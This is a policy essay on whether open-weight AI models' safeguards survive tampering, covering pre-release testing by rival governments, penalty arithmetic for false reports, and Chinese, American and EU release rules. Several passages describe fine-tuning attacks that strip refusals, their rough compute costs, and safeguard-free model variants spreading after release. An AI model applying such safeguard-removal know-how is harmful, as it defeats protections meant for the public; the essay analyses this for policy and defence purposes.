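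Most promises about AI are hard to verify because the evidence sits in someone's data centre. Here the developer publishes the model's weights, so the other government, a university or a third country can download them, run the same attacks and compare the scores without inspectors, sensors or access to secrets. Each attack would cost perhaps only $75,000, even for a model the size of Kimi K3. The rule would also leave each government free to keep an unrestricted model for itself, which makes it easier for both to accept.

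The test can show failure more reliably than success, because an attack that isn't on the list may be cheaper. The promise would therefore have to name the attacks. Otherwise, a developer could break it just because someone later invented a better method. The governments could update the list for new models, but that wouldn't help with models already released.

This is also why a check after release comes too late to contain the model. By the time another government finds that the safeguards fail, thousands of people may have the file, and one of them need only remove the safeguards once and share the result. After OpenAI released gpt-oss, hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

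A check after release can still deter false reports. Suppose a company would gain $50 million by publishing a model that fails the test and claiming that it passed. If inspectors caught one such company in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million to remove the gain. If repeating the test exposed the failure every time, a penalty just above $50 million would be enough. The company might blame the discrepancy on a mistake, so it would also have to publish its test records. Deterrence works only on a company that expects to release more models or has assets its government can reach.

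To prevent a bad release, the other government would have to repeat the test before the company published the weights. Sharing the weights for this test would give the rival only a few weeks' head start if the company went on to publish them. If the model failed and the company held it back, the rival would still have a copy. The visiting testers could avoid this by submitting their attacks to the developer's machines and receiving only the scores. They could later use a hash recorded during the test to check whether the company had published the same model.

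The British and American institutes that assessed Kimi K3 showed that two governments can test a foreign open-weight model together. But they tested it after its release, and they measured its hacking ability without trying to remove its safeguards. China took no part in designing the test. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects between Washington and Beijing would be an obvious place to start developing a test that both accept.

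### Proposals for release rules

At present each developer decides for itself whether to release a model. Petropoulos and colleagues use the example of gpt-oss, which OpenAI delayed in July 2025 so that it could attack the model and compare it with those already available. They consider this sensible but object that every release raises the standard for the next one, and that nobody outside the company had authority over the decision. Within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

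Özcan and colleagues instead propose tiers, in which developers of more capable models would need stronger evidence of safety before publishing the weights. In a later article, the same team suggests that some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes, much as researchers get restricted access to medical databases. Tiers would suit an international agreement reasonably well, because two governments could start with the top tier and leave the hundreds of thousands of smaller models alone. Restricting weights to verified users is a weaker arrangement, since one dishonest user could leak them.

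Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the US government should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A safer American model would protect people who choose it for its quality. But it would not stop someone who wants a model without safeguards from downloading a Chinese one, so this approach also works better with an international agreement.

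### What China, the United States and the EU require

No major power yet makes the release of weights depend on a common test of tamper resistance.

| | Position on open-weight releases, late 2026 | Does it ask whether safeguards survive tampering? |
|---|---|---|
| China | automatic licences for open-source release, under a draft published in October | no |
| United States | voluntary federal review, reportedly not applied to American open-weight models | no |
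| European Union | legal duties for the largest models, plus a voluntary code | the code does, without a common test |

China's President Xi called for more open-source AI in July 2026, but the same speech demanded security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, judged that Beijing had not decided how to balance these aims. Officials had been discussing limits with Alibaba and other companies since June. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* lists options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside the country.

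The October draft was milder on open weights. 谢 and 黄 report that technology already public through open-source release would fall outside the controls, and that new open-source releases would get automatic licences, issued more or less on filing. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, partly because the ministry fears that non-state actors could obtain it. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on the state's most sensitive data. Consultation closed on 15 November, with final rules to follow. Automatic licences would still give the ministry a list of releases, and it could later make a test a condition of the licence.

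**The United States.** The Trump administration has set up a voluntary review of leading models before release. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that the review exempts open-weight models made by American companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Oddly, Washington has acted most forcefully on closed models, as in the June order to Anthropic, even though their developers can repair a weak safeguard. It has left alone American open-weight models, whose safeguards nobody can repair after release. It had made the same choice in the January 2025 rule on exporting weights, which covered only closed models, as a LessWrong essay also called *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out.

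Officials have been tougher on Chinese models. Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", and more than 230 companies and organisations, along with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to a second article in Lawfare. The dispute began with allegations that Chinese companies had copied American models through their outputs, so sanctions would punish copying regardless of how good a model's safeguards were. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers, like everyone else, should have to reduce foreseeable risks. The industry's letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released.

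**The European Union.** The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, whether or not it publishes the weights. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Under the Code, developers should use safety measures that hold up under attack, such as fine-tuning attacks, and take into account how they plan to release the model. Of the three powers, the EU comes closest to having a rule on tamper resistance.

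The Act requires much less of the person who removes the safeguards. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, that means it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model right at the 10²⁵ line, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ a second at best, so the 18,750 chip-hours for restoring missing knowledge come to no more than 7 × 10²², about a fiftieth of the threshold. Removing refusals takes thousands of times less computation than the threshold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* calls this a regulatory blind spot.

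### The case against restricting open weights

That paper is also the fullest statement of the opposing case. Its author, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restricting open weights aims at the wrong target and harms the countries with the least computing power.

Gomes's technical argument is that the main vulnerability is fine-tuning, which isn't limited to open-weight models. The experiment that undid a model's safety training with ten examples worked on an open-weight Llama model and also on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. A rule about publishing weights would not prevent the fine-tuning of closed models. A company that sells fine-tuning can still refuse the job or withdraw the altered model, though, so the rule addresses more of the problem than Gomes acknowledges.

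The argument about access is stronger. Most countries can't train their own leading models, so open weights are one of the few ways they can adapt AI to their languages and institutions without sending data abroad. If richer countries cut off the supply, Gomes expects users to turn to unsupervised tools, smuggled hardware and providers outside Western rules. Some of his evidence is indirect, such as a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden chatbots. That shows people get around office rules, but it is weak evidence about governments. Smuggling is better documented. American prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months.

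*Model Panic*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, asks whether closing off one provider controls a capability or only decides who gets it easily. For governments with ample means, it mostly affects how easily they get it. But removal cost works on small groups in just this way, by making a capability harder to get, so this objection is more damaging to a rule aimed at states than to one aimed at diffusion.

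Gomes would rather put controls in the chips. His starting rules would have chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size, tie the most capable models to approved machines, and require hardware to check in periodically with an overseeing authority. He imagines an international body somewhat like the IAEA backing these rules. The recording rule has the same gap that he finds in European law. Tying models to approved machines would work better, but a model that runs only on those machines is no longer open in the way that the poorer countries he discusses need. He accepts that older chips without these features would keep running for years.

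Europe faces a similar dilemma. *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems*, from the Centre for Future Generations, argues that uncritically adopting Chinese open-weight models would only replace one dependency with another.

A rule on tamper resistance needn't amount to a ban, which partly addresses Gomes's objection. Developers could still publish any model that met the rule, and governments everywhere could still download it. The drawbacks would depend on how developers met it. The most durable safeguards so far come from leaving whole subjects out of the training data, which for biology could mean a model that knows less about viruses. A country with its own leading laboratories could train a version that includes the missing material, but a country that relies on published weights would have to use its few chips to restore that material before studying an outbreak with the model.
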